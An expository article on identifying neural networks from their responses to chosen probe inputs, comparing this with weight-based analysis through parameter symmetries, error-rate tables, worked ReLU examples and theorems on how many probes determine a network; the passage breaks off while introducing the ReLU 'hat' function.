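# Black-box fingerprinting of neural networks by their responses to probe inputs, compared with weight-based analysis

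## What a fingerprint is and what the tester can see

Black-box fingerprinting describes a neural network by its behaviour. A tester sends the network chosen inputs, records the outputs, and uses them to compare the network with others. The tester doesn't need the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network computes. This is useful because the owners of most commercial models keep the weights private, and a customer who rents a model over the internet sees little beyond its name and its replies. Weight-based analysis examines the weights directly. For language models, it is more reliable than black-box fingerprinting when the weights are available, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), because outputs vary randomly while the weights stay fixed.

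A probe is an input that a tester gives a network to record its output. The tester gives every network in a comparison the same list of probes, called the probe set. A network's fingerprint is the record of its responses to the probe set, or a summary computed from that record. Usually the tester has the fingerprint of a known reference model and wants to know how a suspect model, whose identity or origin is in doubt, is related to the reference model.

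The idea comes from security work on image classifiers and from reinforcement learning. In security, *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) used the word fingerprint for a few inputs that let a customer check that a cloud service was running the customer's model unaltered, and *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) introduced a test of ownership for classifiers that somebody may have stolen. In reinforcement learning, where a policy is a network that picks an agent's actions, *Policy Evaluation Networks* (Harb, Schaul and colleagues, 2020) introduced "network fingerprinting" to predict a policy's reward from its outputs on a set of learned probes.

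### The network as a function

A neural network f_θ, where θ is the list of all its weights, maps an input x to an output y = f_θ(x). For example, a small image classifier might distinguish cats, dogs and foxes. For one photograph, its last layer might produce raw scores, or logits, of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier labels the photograph "cat" because that class has the highest probability.

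A language model is a function of the same kind with a much longer list of classes. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and its output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such outputs:

p_θ(x₁, …, xₙ) = p_θ(x₁) · p_θ(x₂ | x₁) · … · p_θ(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

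To produce text, the serving software picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the input and runs the network again. The pick is usually random, so the same weights can give different replies to the same prompt. The replies also depend on the deployment configuration, which includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider or developer puts before the user's message), the sampling settings and the numerical precision of the arithmetic. *Stemma* (2026) uses the term "model instance" for a model together with its configuration. A tester of a commercial service has access only to an instance.

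### Levels of access

What the tester can record depends on how much of the computation the interface exposes.

| Access | What one probe yields |
|---|---|
| Top label | The most probable class: "cat" |
| Ranked labels | The k most probable classes in order: "cat, dog, fox" |
| Probabilities or logits | A number for each class or token, or for the top few |
| Sampled text | One random draw from a language model's distribution |
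| Hidden activations | The outputs of the inner layers as well |
| Weights | θ itself, from which the tester can compute everything above |

Black-box access covers the table rows down to sampled text. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "white-box" for full access to the weights and "grey-box" for interfaces that expose limited internal information.

The levels differ widely in how much information a response can carry. *Fingerprinting Classifiers With Benign Inputs* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2023) studies classifiers that have 1,000 classes and return the top one, three or five labels. A single top label has 1,000 possible values, so it can carry at most 10 bits of information. An ordered list of three has nearly a billion possible values, or 30 bits, and a list of five can carry about 50 bits. Real responses carry far less, since accurate classifiers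 agree on most photographs, but a tester who gets less detailed outputs still needs more probes.

Sampled text would have a different place in the table if the table were ordered by information, because it reveals much less than the probabilities behind it. A tester who wants those probabilities has to estimate them by sending the same prompt many times. This is now usually necessary with the strongest commercial models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes a survey of which services return log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities). GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them for five, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew them from Gemini with version 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for its Claude models. In *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, OpenAI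 tells them to remove log-probabilities and the temperature setting, which controls how random the sampling is, from any request that involves reasoning. GPT-6 Astra always reasons, so its tester gets only text, produced after hidden computation and with a level of randomness the tester cannot set.

The tester usually has much better access to the reference model than to the suspect. In He and colleagues' cloud scenario, the customer has the original model on a local machine. The test in *Stemma* needs the source model's logits but only text from the suspect. A test can therefore be black-box with respect to the suspect even if the tester designed its probes with full access to the reference model's internals.

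### From probes to a verdict

In a fingerprinting test, the tester chooses the probes, records the responses, summarises them, computes a distance between two summaries, and decides whether they match. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) group these steps into the three parts named in their title, *Queries, Representation & Detection*, and show that swapping parts between published methods yields about 100 combinations that nobody had tried.

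In the simplest case, the summary is the list of labels. Suppose the reference classifier labels five probes cat, dog, dog, fox, cat, and the suspect labels them cat, dog, fox, fox, cat. They disagree on one probe in five, so the distance is 0.2. If the tester decided beforehand to count any distance up to 0.3 as a match, the two models match. Choosing that threshold is harder than computing the distance. Godinot and colleagues point out that the tester needs a collection of fingerprints from unrelated models, because only those fingerprints show how much unrelated models agree.

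The same steps work on text alone. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used ten requests for a one-word answer, such as a random number from 1 to 100 or a favourite colour, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, for a total of 40 probes. He sent each probe 30 times to most of the 165 models in his study (15 times to the expensive ones) and cleaned up the replies. The summary for each probe is a table of how often each answer occurred. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. In the typical table, the most common answer made up 71% of the replies. The distance between two models is the Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged over the probes, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. An endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a model) passes if its distance from the reference is at or below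 a threshold. The collection cost $34.44. However, Bruckner left out models whose hidden reasoning he could not switch off, a rule that would exclude GPT-6 Astra.

### What testers want to know

Much of the literature is about checking whether an endpoint runs the model its provider claims. A reseller can save money by substituting a smaller model or a quantized one, which is a copy with its weights stored at lower precision. Bruckner cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave outputs that did not fit Meta's reference weights.

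Naming a model from a list is harder, since the tester starts without a hypothesis. Maho and colleagues call this task identification and distinguish it from detection, in which the tester tests for a particular model or family. When the suspect is certain to be on the tester's list, the tester can identify it by elimination. Each response rules out the models that would have responded differently, and in their experiments fewer than three images were often enough. If the suspect may be a variant that the tester has never seen, elimination can rule out every candidate, and the tester has to use statistical similarity instead.

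Tracing descent means deciding whether a suspect is a derived model, meaning one made from another by fine-tuning (further training on new data), pruning (deleting weights), quantization, merging with other models, or distillation (training on the original's outputs). The tester can't expect exact agreement between the two models, and no single threshold of agreement works for every case, because a light fine-tune changes a model much less than a heavy one. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares the suspect's similarity to the alleged parent with its similarity to a group of control models. The test finds descent only if the suspect is clearly more similar to the alleged parent than to any of the controls.

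Fingerprints can also serve as an index for finding models. Kahana, Nathan and colleagues (2025), in *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?*, looked at 1.2 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and found that over 30% had no documentation page and another 28.9% had an empty one or an unfilled template. A user who wants a classifier that recognises dogs therefore can't rely on documentation to find one. Their method instead runs a fixed set of images through every classifier and searches the responses. Researchers can also train a second network to predict a model's properties, such as its accuracy, from its fingerprint.

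### Requirements and error rates

Godinot and colleagues want a fingerprint to have four properties. It should be effective, meaning that the test flags an exact copy with high probability, and robust, meaning that the test still flags the copy after fine-tuning, pruning or similar changes. It should also be unique, so that the test does not flag models of independent origin, and efficient, so that the test needs few queries to the suspect model.

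There is a trade-off between robustness and uniqueness. Cao and colleagues explain it using the classification boundary, the set of inputs at which a classifier's label switches from one class to another. Almost any competent classifier gives the same label to a probe far from the boundary, so that probe cannot identify a particular model. Because the label of a probe right on the boundary changes after the slightest modification to the model, they look for probes in between. Some uses need sensitivity to changes instead of robustness. He and colleagues look for probes whose outputs change if anyone alters a small part of the weights, and they detected more than 99% of such alterations with fewer than ten queries. The tester therefore has to decide first which changes make a different model, since the outputs cannot determine that. Liu and colleagues also distinguish ordinary modification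 from deliberate evasion. A method that survives ordinary modification, which is all that *Stemma* sets out to handle, may fail against a provider who recognises the probes.

No threshold separates the cases perfectly. Suppose a tester compares 100 pairs of fingerprints that come from the same model on two occasions, and 1,000 pairs that come from unrelated models, with these invented results:

| Threshold | Same-model pairs above it (false rejections) | Unrelated pairs below it (false matches) |
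|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| 0.15 | 7 of 100 (7%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) |
| 0.20 | 2 of 100 (2%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common, here 7%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest or unrelated models that a test wrongly flags, and which column it comes from depends on the use. A theft test flags models that match, so its false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.10 is 1%. An endpoint audit flags providers whose models don't match, so at the same threshold it wrongly flags 20% of honest providers.

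Bruckner reports an equal error rate of 7.3% with all 40 probes and 10.6% with eight probes (about 120 queries). His same-model pairs are two halves of a single round of data collection, which makes the test easier than a real audit, where the reference and the suspect may run on different hardware in different weeks. Even a 7% error rate produces many false accusations if most providers are honest. Among 1,000 honest endpoints and 100 dishonest ones, a test with that error rate would flag 70 honest endpoints along with 93 dishonest ones. This is a reason to prefer the measure that Godinot and colleagues use, which is the share of stolen models a test detects when its false-positive rate is held to 5% or less.

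Any such figure is weak evidence if the tester chose the threshold using the same models that produced it. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) used the number of tokens that an endpoint counts in a prompt as a fingerprint, which recognised model families perfectly on the development data. The final test kept the threshold fixed and used new models. Only half of this held-out set yielded a usable measurement, and within that half the test identified 50% of the related pairs.

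### Watermarks and linear probes

A model's owner can watermark it by altering its training so that it gives, for instance, preset labels to a few secret images, and can later check a suspect model for those labels. A fingerprint requires no change to the model, so it doesn't reduce accuracy and works on models already in use. By comparison, Cao and colleagues cite a watermark of only 20 images that lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy by half a percentage point. A watermark is stronger evidence, however, because a secret key ties it to its owner, while a fingerprint shows only a degree of similarity. Godinot and colleagues also note that fingerprinting, unlike watermarking, offers no theoretical guarantee on false alarms.

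The literature does not consistently distinguish fingerprints from watermarks. Xu and colleagues call planted marks "invasive" fingerprints and unplanted ones "intrinsic" fingerprints. Instructional Fingerprinting is effectively a watermark, despite its name. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes it as binding secret prompts to preset responses through fine-tuning.

"Probe" is ambiguous too. In fingerprinting it means an input, but in interpretability research a linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's hidden activations, for example to see whether the activations at some layer reveal that a sentence is in the past tense. A black-box tester can't train one because they can't see the hidden activations. Hidden-layer probing also requires access to these activations, but it doesn't use a classifier. Instead, the tester records the inner layers' activations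 on each probe input along with the final output.

Herrmann and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices*, named the broader divide between mechanistic methods, which analyze the weights, and functionalist methods, which use only inputs and outputs. According to *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024), the functionalist approach avoids problems such as parameter symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the model's function unchanged, but its scope is narrower because it treats the entire model as a black box.

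## Why different weights can give the same fingerprint

A fingerprint depends on a network's weights only through its outputs. Suppose that two weight settings θ and θ′ are functionally equivalent, which means that f_θ(x) = f_θ′(x) for every input x. They then give the same responses to any probe set x₁, …, xₙ, and any summary F of those responses is the same too:

F(f_θ(x₁), …, f_θ(xₙ)) = F(f_θ′(x₁), …, f_θ′(xₙ))

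The tester gets this invariance without knowing which changes to the weights preserve the function. For a language model that returns sampled text, the distribution of replies stays the same, though individual replies may differ. In *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies*, Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) give this invariance as a reason to use Harb and colleagues' method of predicting a policy's reward, since neither symmetries in the weights nor the choice of architecture affects the policy's outputs on the probes.

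A method that reads the weights has to deal with each parameter symmetry separately, and there are several kinds.

### Permutations, rescalings and sign flips

A layer of a simple feedforward network computes y_ℓ = φ(W_ℓ y_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ), where W_ℓ is a matrix of weights, b_ℓ is a list of biases and φ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. The hidden neurons have no natural order. If Π is a matrix that reorders them, the change

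W_ℓ → ΠW_ℓ, b_ℓ → Πb_ℓ, W_{ℓ+1} → W_{ℓ+1}Π⁻¹

has no effect on the output, because φ(Πz) = Πφ(z) and the next layer undoes the reordering. A layer of n neurons has n! orders. The policies in Faccio and colleagues' experiments have two hidden layers of 256 neurons, so each policy has more than 10¹⁰¹³ equivalent arrangements from permutation alone.

Rescaling depends on the nonlinearity. The most common choice in simple networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is ρ(t) = max(0, t). Since ρ(λt) = λρ(t) for any λ > 0, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ changes nothing downstream. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, write both symmetries in one formula:

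W′_ℓ = Π_ℓ Λ_ℓ W_ℓ Λ_{ℓ−1}⁻¹ Π_{ℓ−1}⁻¹, b′_ℓ = Π_ℓ Λ_ℓ b_ℓ

Each Λ_ℓ is a diagonal matrix of positive scaling factors. Π and Λ are the identity at the input and output layers, because the order and scale of inputs and outputs matter.

Tanh neurons can't be rescaled like ReLU neurons, but flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights preserves the network's function, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ combinations of flips.

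### Changes of basis in attention heads

Language models are mostly transformers, whose attention heads have a much larger freedom. A head turns its input X, a matrix with one row per token, into queries, keys and values. It compares queries with keys to decide how much each token draws on the others, and then mixes the values accordingly:

head(X) = softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d) X W_V W_O

The matrices W_Q and W_K enter only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, and W_V and W_O only through W_V W_O. For any invertible d × d matrices M and R, the following changes therefore cancel out:

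W_Q → W_Q M, W_K → W_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ

W_V → W_V R, W_O → R⁻¹ W_O

The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists both, along with permutation of whole heads. Outputs can therefore reveal at most the product W_V W_O, not its two factors, as *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) points out. Low-rank adapters, which store a fine-tuning update as a product BA of two thin matrices, have the same ambiguity, because (BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible matrix M.

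Real language models have somewhat less freedom than this. Many, including Llama, use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. M must then commute with the rotations, which leaves one rotation and one scaling for each pair of coordinates. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that no other changes are possible on the query–key side. Many models also let several heads share one set of keys, and those heads must share M. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts the free parameters that remain. For a layer with 32 heads of dimension 128 and eight groups of keys, the count falls from 524,288 to 1,024. The rotations don't apply to the values, so R can still be any invertible matrix, though heads that share values must share R.

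The feedforward blocks of Llama-style models also have a rescaling symmetry, even though they don't use ReLU. Each hidden unit is the product of a gate and a linear signal. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that multiplying the linear signal's weights by a constant and dividing the unit's outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the output unchanged.

These equalities hold in exact arithmetic. On a computer, changing the basis can change the last digits when the software rounds the new weights to their stored precision, so *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) treats such cases separately from strict equality.

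### A worked example

Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, use a small network with one input and two hidden layers of two neurons each:

N(x) = −ρ(ρ(−x) + ρ(2x)) + ρ(ρ(−x) + 1)

The first-layer weights are −1 and 2. The second-layer matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), with biases 0 and 1, and the output weights are −1 and 1. On the probe x = 1, the first layer gives ρ(−1) = 0 and ρ(2) = 2, the second layer gives ρ(0 + 2) = 2 and ρ(0 + 1) = 1, and the output is −2 + 1 = −1. On the probes −1, 0, 1 and 2, the network returns 1, 1, −1 and −3.

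Swapping the two first-layer neurons exchanges the first-layer weights, which become 2 and −1, and the columns of the second-layer matrix, whose rows become (1, 1) and (0, 1). Two weights change by 3 and two by 1, so the Euclidean distance between the old and new weights is √(9 + 9 + 1 + 1) = √20 ≈ 4.47. The table compares this swap with two smaller changes.

| Change to N | Distance moved in weights | Outputs on −1, 0, 1, 2 |
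|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1, 1, −1, −3 |
| Swap the first-layer neurons | 4.47 | 1, 1, −1, −3 |
| Halve the weight 2 and double that neuron's outgoing weights | 1.41 | 1, 1, −1, −3 |
| Exchange the second-layer columns only | 1.41 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |

The last change is an incomplete swap, which produces a different function. Its weights are much closer to N's than those of the complete swap, and exactly as close as those of the harmless rescaling. Distance between raw weights is therefore a poor guide to whether two networks behave alike, while the four probes sort these cases correctly.

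The swap preserves the network's outputs but not its hidden activations. For the probe x = 1, the first layer's activations change from (0, 2) to (2, 0), so a tester who records them has to account for permutations again.

### When two ReLU networks compute the same function

Functionally equivalent networks can also differ in depth. Zhang and Bölcskei give this pair:

ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) = ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1)

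The left side is a network with two hidden layers of one neuron each, and the right side has one hidden layer of two neurons. Both return 0 when x is below 0, x when x is between 0 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. Permutations and rescalings keep the number of layers fixed, so no combination of them turns one network into the other. A method that compares weights entry by entry can't be applied to them because their entries don't correspond.

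For tanh networks, an earlier proof by Vlačić and Bölcskei had established that sign flips and permutations are the only symmetries. Zhang and Bölcskei settle the harder ReLU case by translating networks into logic. In Łukasiewicz logic, truth values run from 0 to 1 and the connectives are

x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1), x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y), ¬x = 1 − x

The operations of Łukasiewicz logic generalise "and", "or" and "not", and each can be computed by a tiny ReLU network. For example, x ⊙ y is ρ(x + y − 1), where ρ is the ReLU function. Writing a formula for each neuron and nesting the formulas layer by layer gives one formula with the same values as the network. The logician C. C. Chang proved in the 1950s that if two such formulas agree on all inputs, the axioms of the logic suffice to rewrite one as the other in finitely many steps. Two ReLU networks with integer weights therefore compute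 the same function if and only if their formulas can be rewritten into each other using the axioms. Rational weights require extra axioms for division, and real weights require axioms for multiplication by any number between 0 and 1.

Individual axioms correspond to symmetries. The rule x ⊙ y = y ⊙ x is a permutation of neurons, and the multiplication axioms give rescaling. The associative rule x ⊙ (y ⊙ z) = (x ⊙ y) ⊙ z gives a symmetry that spans several layers:

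ρ(x + ρ(y + z − 1) − 1) = ρ(ρ(x + y − 1) + z − 1), for x, y, z between 0 and 1

The inner neuron combines y with z in the left network and x with y in the right one. For x = 0.9, y = 0.8 and z = 0.6, it outputs 0.4 on the left and 0.7 on the right, yet both networks return 0.3. The earlier pair, whose networks differ in depth, is a milder case. Its inner neuron never switches off for inputs between 0 and 1, so the extra layer adds no nonlinearity there. Zhang and Bölcskei call such symmetries "pseudo-deep".

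The theorem covers non-degenerate feedforward networks with a single output, on inputs from a bounded box. A network is non-degenerate if every hidden neuron is on for some inputs in the box and off for others, no two neurons in a layer compute the same function of that layer's inputs, and every hidden neuron has at least one nonzero outgoing weight. The example network N is degenerate because ρ(ρ(−x) + 1) is never off. Neither second-layer ReLU ever receives a negative input, so the two ρ(−x) terms cancel and N(x) = 1 − ρ(2x), which needs only one hidden neuron.

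The theorem guarantees that a sequence of rewriting steps exists, and a computer could find it by enumerating derivations. But nobody knows an efficient general procedure, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical test of equivalence. It also doesn't cover transformers, because softmax, unlike ReLU, isn't piecewise linear. According to *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026), the existence and number of parameter symmetries in general remain open questions.

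### Hidden symmetries

Even within one fixed ReLU architecture, some weight settings have more freedom than permutation and rescaling provide. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe four ways in which this happens:

- A neuron never switches on for any input, so small changes to its incoming weights have no effect.
- Two neurons in consecutive layers are never on together, which makes the weight between them irrelevant.
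- A later ReLU sets to zero a region where earlier layers had drawn distinctions, and the weights behind those distinctions stop mattering.
- The activations that reach a neuron all lie in a flat subspace, so that different weights can agree on every activation that actually occurs.

"Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks" proves that if no layer is narrower than the input, a set of weight settings with positive volume has no hidden symmetries, meaning ways to change the weights without changing the outputs, other than permuting and rescaling neurons. Under related conditions, an attacker can recover a network's weights from queries, up to permutation and rescaling. Positive volume can still be a small share of all weight settings, so the paper also estimates that share by experiment. The experiments drew 5,000 random weight settings for each architecture and counted the independent ways small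 weight changes altered the outputs. A count at the theoretical maximum suggests no hidden symmetries.

| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The percentages are the shares of networks measured at the maximum count. The method can only underestimate the count, so the true shares may be higher. In these runs the input was as wide as the hidden layers. When the input was fixed at five dimensions, slightly fewer networks reached the maximum as the hidden layers got wider. The networks were tiny and untrained, so the exact figures don't carry over to large trained models. The results do show that correcting for permutation and rescaling can still leave many equivalent networks looking different.

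### How weight-based methods cope

The simplest remedy is to replace the weights with statistics, such as the mean and variance of each layer. Reordering neurons doesn't change these, but rescaling does. For example, halving the weight 2 in N moves the first-layer mean from 0.5 to 0. Statistics also don't record which neurons each weight connects, so the half-finished swap in the table above has the same statistics as N in every layer but computes a different function. For attention heads, the statistic has to be chosen carefully. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) examines two published ways of comparing heads and finds that both can change under an arbitrary change of basis inside the heads, so part of the measured similarity may come from the choice of basis.

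Another approach is to train an ordinary network on flattened lists of weights, randomly permuting the neurons of the training examples so that it learns to ignore their order. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses this as a baseline. The method extends easily to rescaling or any other symmetry that the researcher can sample. But the network learns invariance only approximately, and no training run can cover more than a tiny fraction of 10¹⁰¹³ arrangements.

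Alignment reorders one network's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to another's, then compares the weights. In the worked example, each of the two hidden layers has two possible orders, so trying all four combinations finds the swap and reduces the distance from 4.47 to 0. Larger networks have far too many orders to try, so the search looks for a good match that may not be the best one. Alignment also has to be repeated for every pair of networks, and one-to-one matching requires layers of equal width. Alignment can't line up the two networks of different depth.

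For continuous symmetries, it is often better to compute a quantity that the symmetry can't change. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) represents each attention head by the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, which removes the choice of basis before alignment begins. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) characterises heads with the same kind of product, without running the model. For ReLU networks, Stock and Gribonval multiply the weights along each path from input to output. A rescaling multiplies one weight on the path by λ and divides the next by λ, so the product stays the same. However, the number of paths grows as the product of the layer widths, and permuting neurons still changes the order of the paths.

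The most systematic approach builds permutation symmetry into the network that reads the weights. Zhou and colleagues stack layers that are equivariant, meaning that if someone permutes the neurons of the input network, the layer's output permutes in the same way. Leaving out biases, each layer computes a new value for the weight in row j and column k of layer i as

H(W)⁽ⁱ⁾_jk = Σ_s aⁱˢ W⁽ˢ⁾_⋆⋆ + b₁ W⁽ⁱ⁾_⋆k + b₂ W⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾_k⋆ + c₁ W⁽ⁱ⁾_j⋆ + c₂ W⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾_⋆j + d W⁽ⁱ⁾_jk

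A star stands for a sum or average over that index. Each new value combines the old weight, the totals for the two neurons that weight connects, and the totals for whole layers. The learned coefficients a, b, c and d may differ between layers but not between neurons, which makes the order of the neurons irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues prove that every linear equivariant layer has this form. To get a single prediction, such as the network's accuracy, they add a final step that sums or averages over all rows and columns.

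Sharing coefficients also makes the method practical. An unrestricted linear layer that maps 100,000 weights to 100,000 values has 10 billion coefficients, while the number in the shared version grows only with the square of the network's depth. However, the formula also treats input and output neurons as interchangeable, which is wrong for a classifier whose first output means "cat". Zhou and colleagues fix this by attaching position labels to those neurons, or by using a larger layer that treats only hidden neurons as interchangeable.

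The first designs handled only simple feedforward and convolutional networks. *Universal Neural Functionals* (Zhou, Finn and Harrison, 2024) automates the construction. The user specifies which dimensions of which weight arrays permute together, and an algorithm generates every linear equivariant layer for that architecture, including recurrent networks and transformers. The method covers only permutations. Researchers can design layers for other symmetries only if they already know them, and hidden symmetries vary from one weight setting to the next.

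### What invariance costs

Output fingerprints avoid all this work by discarding everything about a network except its responses, including information about how it will react to further training. Take a ReLU neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v, whose contribution on the probe x = 1 is wv. The settings (w, v) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are functionally equivalent and both give 1. A gradient step of size 0.01 that lowers this output reduces w by 0.01v and v by 0.01w. The first neuron's contribution drops to 0.98, and the second's drops to 0. *Same Function, Different Gradients* describes the same effect for queries and keys.

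The fingerprint also hides the algorithm. Zhang and Bölcskei show two networks that return the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1:

ρ(x − y) + ρ(y) and ρ(y − x) + ρ(x)

The first starts from y and adds any excess of x over y, while the second starts from x. For the inputs 0.9 and 0.4, the hidden neurons output 0.5 and 0.4 in the first network and 0 and 0.9 in the second, and both networks return 0.9. A tester can separate these two by probing outside the intended range, since at x = −1, y = −2 they return 1 and 0. That doesn't work for another of their pairs:

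ρ(ρ(4x − 3) + ρ(2x − 1) − 1) and ρ(3ρ(2x − 1) − 2)

Both networks compute max(0, 6x − 5) for every real x, so no probe can distinguish them. The first network has a neuron that switches on at x = 3/4 and the second does not, but this difference is visible only in the weights or the hidden activations.

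## How many probes determine a network

Two networks that compute different functions disagree on some input, but a tester who doesn't know where they disagree may never probe that input. The number of probes needed depends on what the tester already knows about the suspect. If the suspect is one of n known networks, n − 1 probes are always enough. If it could be any network with a given architecture, there are infinitely many candidates, and the number depends on the network's nonlinearity.

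### A finite list of known networks

*Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* treats the first case as a game. An "interrogator" has a list of n programs that always halt, no two of which compute the same function, and must identify which one it has been given as a black box. The paper proves that n − 1 probes are always enough. Any group of two or more candidates contains two that disagree on some input, and that input splits the group into programs that give a particular answer and programs that don't. Each split adds one group, so n − 1 splits separate all n candidates. The interrogator can find all these inputs from the list before querying the black box, so a fixed probe set is enough.

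Adaptive probing, in which each probe depends on the earlier responses, sometimes needs far fewer probes. The table shows three sets of four functions, with each function written as its responses to the inputs 1, 2 and 3.

| The four functions | Fixed probes needed | Adaptive probes needed (worst case) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1), (2,2,2), (3,3,3), (4,4,4) | 1 | 1 |
| (0,2,3), (1,0,3), (1,2,0), (1,2,3) | 3 | 3 |
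| (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,0,0), (1,0,1) | 3 | 2 |

The first two rows follow examples in the paper. One probe is enough to tell the constant functions in the first row apart. In the second row, each function returns its input unchanged except for one value, where it returns 0 (for the last function, that value is 4). Each probe can confirm or eliminate only one candidate, so identifying the function takes three probes in the worst case. With n functions of this kind, the worst case is n − 1 probes, whether fixed or adaptive.

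In the third row, the response to input 1 determines the next probe, which is input 2 after a 0 and input 3 after a 1. A fixed probe set has to include all three inputs. With ten levels of this branching, there are 1,024 functions, and adaptive probing needs 10 probes while a fixed set needs 1,023.

The paper uses formal languages to prove its own exponential gap between adaptive and fixed probing. Each word is a run of the first letter, then a run of the second, and so on. The languages differ in how much longer each later run is than the first. Each language defines a function that takes the beginning of a word and returns the letters that can come next. With six letters and ten possible lengths for each later run, identifying the function takes about 50 adaptive probes, or at least 90,000 probes chosen in advance, because a probe about the last run is informative only if all the earlier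 runs have the right lengths. Sampling a long reply from a language model is adaptive in the same sense, since each generated token becomes part of the next input.

If each response has r possible values, N probes can produce at most r^N different records, so distinguishing n models takes at least log n / log r probes. Kahana and colleagues found 1.2 million models on Hugging Face. For that many classifiers with 1,000 possible labels, the minimum is three probes and the maximum is one fewer than the number of models. Real lists usually need a number close to the minimum. Maho and colleagues found that fewer than three images were often enough to identify a classifier.

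### Every function an architecture can compute

*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second case. Its main theorem covers networks whose output is an analytic function of the input and the weights, meaning that the output equals a convergent power series near every point. This includes networks built from tanh, sigmoid, sine, SiLU and softmax, but not ReLU networks, because ReLU has a corner at 0. An analytic function that is zero on even a tiny interval is zero everywhere, so two analytic networks can't agree throughout one region and differ in another.

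Let q be the number of parameters (weights and biases). The theorem states that for almost any choice of 2q + 1 probes p₁, …, p_{2q+1}, and for all weight settings θ and θ′,

f_θ(p_j) = f_θ′(p_j) for every j ⟺ f_θ(x) = f_θ′(x) for every x

"Almost any" means that probes drawn at random from a continuous distribution work with probability 1. The same probe set also works for every pair of networks, which fingerprinting requires.

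The result resembles the fact that n + 1 values determine a polynomial of degree n. Two weight settings together contain 2q numbers. Each probe adds an equation setting the two networks' responses equal, and a typical equation removes at least one dimension from the set of pairs that compute different functions but have matched on every probe so far. After 2q probes only isolated pairs can remain, and one more probe eliminates them. If one network is a reference with known weights, only the other network's q weights can vary, so by the same argument q + 1 probes are enough.

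A network with one input, four hidden tanh neurons and one output has eight weights and five biases. Its 13 parameters require 27 probes, and a model with 7 billion parameters requires 14,000,000,001 probes.

In general, the number of probes the theorem requires can't be reduced much. Sarangi and colleagues prove that for sine networks with one hidden layer, 2q − 2 probes can fail, and that the failing probe sets fill a region of positive volume. For a 13-parameter sine network, the minimum number that guarantees success for almost any probe set is therefore between 25 and 27. A carefully chosen smaller set might still work, and other activation functions may need fewer. The theorem also requires just as many probes for networks with many outputs, because its proof combines the outputs into a single number, the squared distance between two responses.

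Since such a fingerprint determines the function, it also determines every property of the function. Sarangi and colleagues use this to prove a universality theorem for networks whose inputs and weights stay within bounded ranges. For any property that changes continuously with the function, and any error tolerance, some feedforward network can predict the property within that tolerance for every weight setting from the 2q + 1 responses alone. This covers average loss on a test set but, strictly, not accuracy, because an arbitrarily small change in the outputs can flip a label. The theorem doesn't limit how large the predictor must be or show that training would find it.

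### The hat function

For ReLU networks, no finite probe set is enough. Three ReLU neurons can draw a "hat", which is flat at zero, rises in a straight line to a peak at c, falls back to zero at the same rate and stays there:

h(x) = ρ(x − c + r) − 2ρ(x − c) + ρ(x − c − r) = max(0, r − |x − c|)

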